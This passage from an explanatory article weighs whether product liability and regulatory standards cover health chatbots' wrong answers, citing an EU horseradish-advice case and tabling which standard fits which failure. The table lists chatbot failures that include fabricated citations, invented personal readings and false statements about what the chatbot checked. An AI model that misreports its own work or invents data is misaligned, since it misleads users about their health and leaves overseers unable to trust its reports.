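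European law has long protected publishers on similar grounds. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper reader who had a painful skin reaction after following a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but still excludes information itself. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is more like software or information.

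Critics reply that how people use the product matters more than how the company describes it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. In surveys, many US adults say they have asked chatbots about the cause of their symptoms.

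The comparison with a newspaper is also weaker when the answer is about one person. A column on blood pressure leaves readers to decide whether it applies to them, but sentence (c) is a recommendation based on the man's own reading, and a disclaimer below the answer doesn't change that. The critics have the better argument for answers like this one, while the companies' position is reasonable for general questions such as what VO2 max means.

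Settling this dispute would not solve the grounding problem, because a rule that applied only to diagnoses would not cover unsupported information such as "You are in the bottom 20% of men your age."

### Which standard addresses which failure

The table lists the closest standard for each failure and whether it applies to an ordinary chatbot that its maker does not market as a medical device.

| Failure | Closest standard | Does it apply to the chatbot's answer? |
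|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | FTC rule on claims that refer to studies | Unsettled |
| Real source that does not support the sentence | The same FTC rule, and GRADE for overstated certainty | FTC: unsettled. GRADE: only by choice |
| Citation added after the model had settled on the claim | None | No |
| Guideline named but not applied | FDA advice to show how the patient's data match the criteria | No, it covers software for professionals |
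| Percentile without a reference dataset | FDA advice to explain comparisons with a reference database | No, it covers software for professionals |
| Invented personal reading | Google's checks for factuality and hallucinations | Only if the developer adopts them |
| Trend or cause that the data cannot show | FDA advice to point out missing or unexpected data | No, it covers software for professionals |
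| False statement about what the chatbot checked | Automatic event records under the EU AI Act | No, only to high-risk systems |
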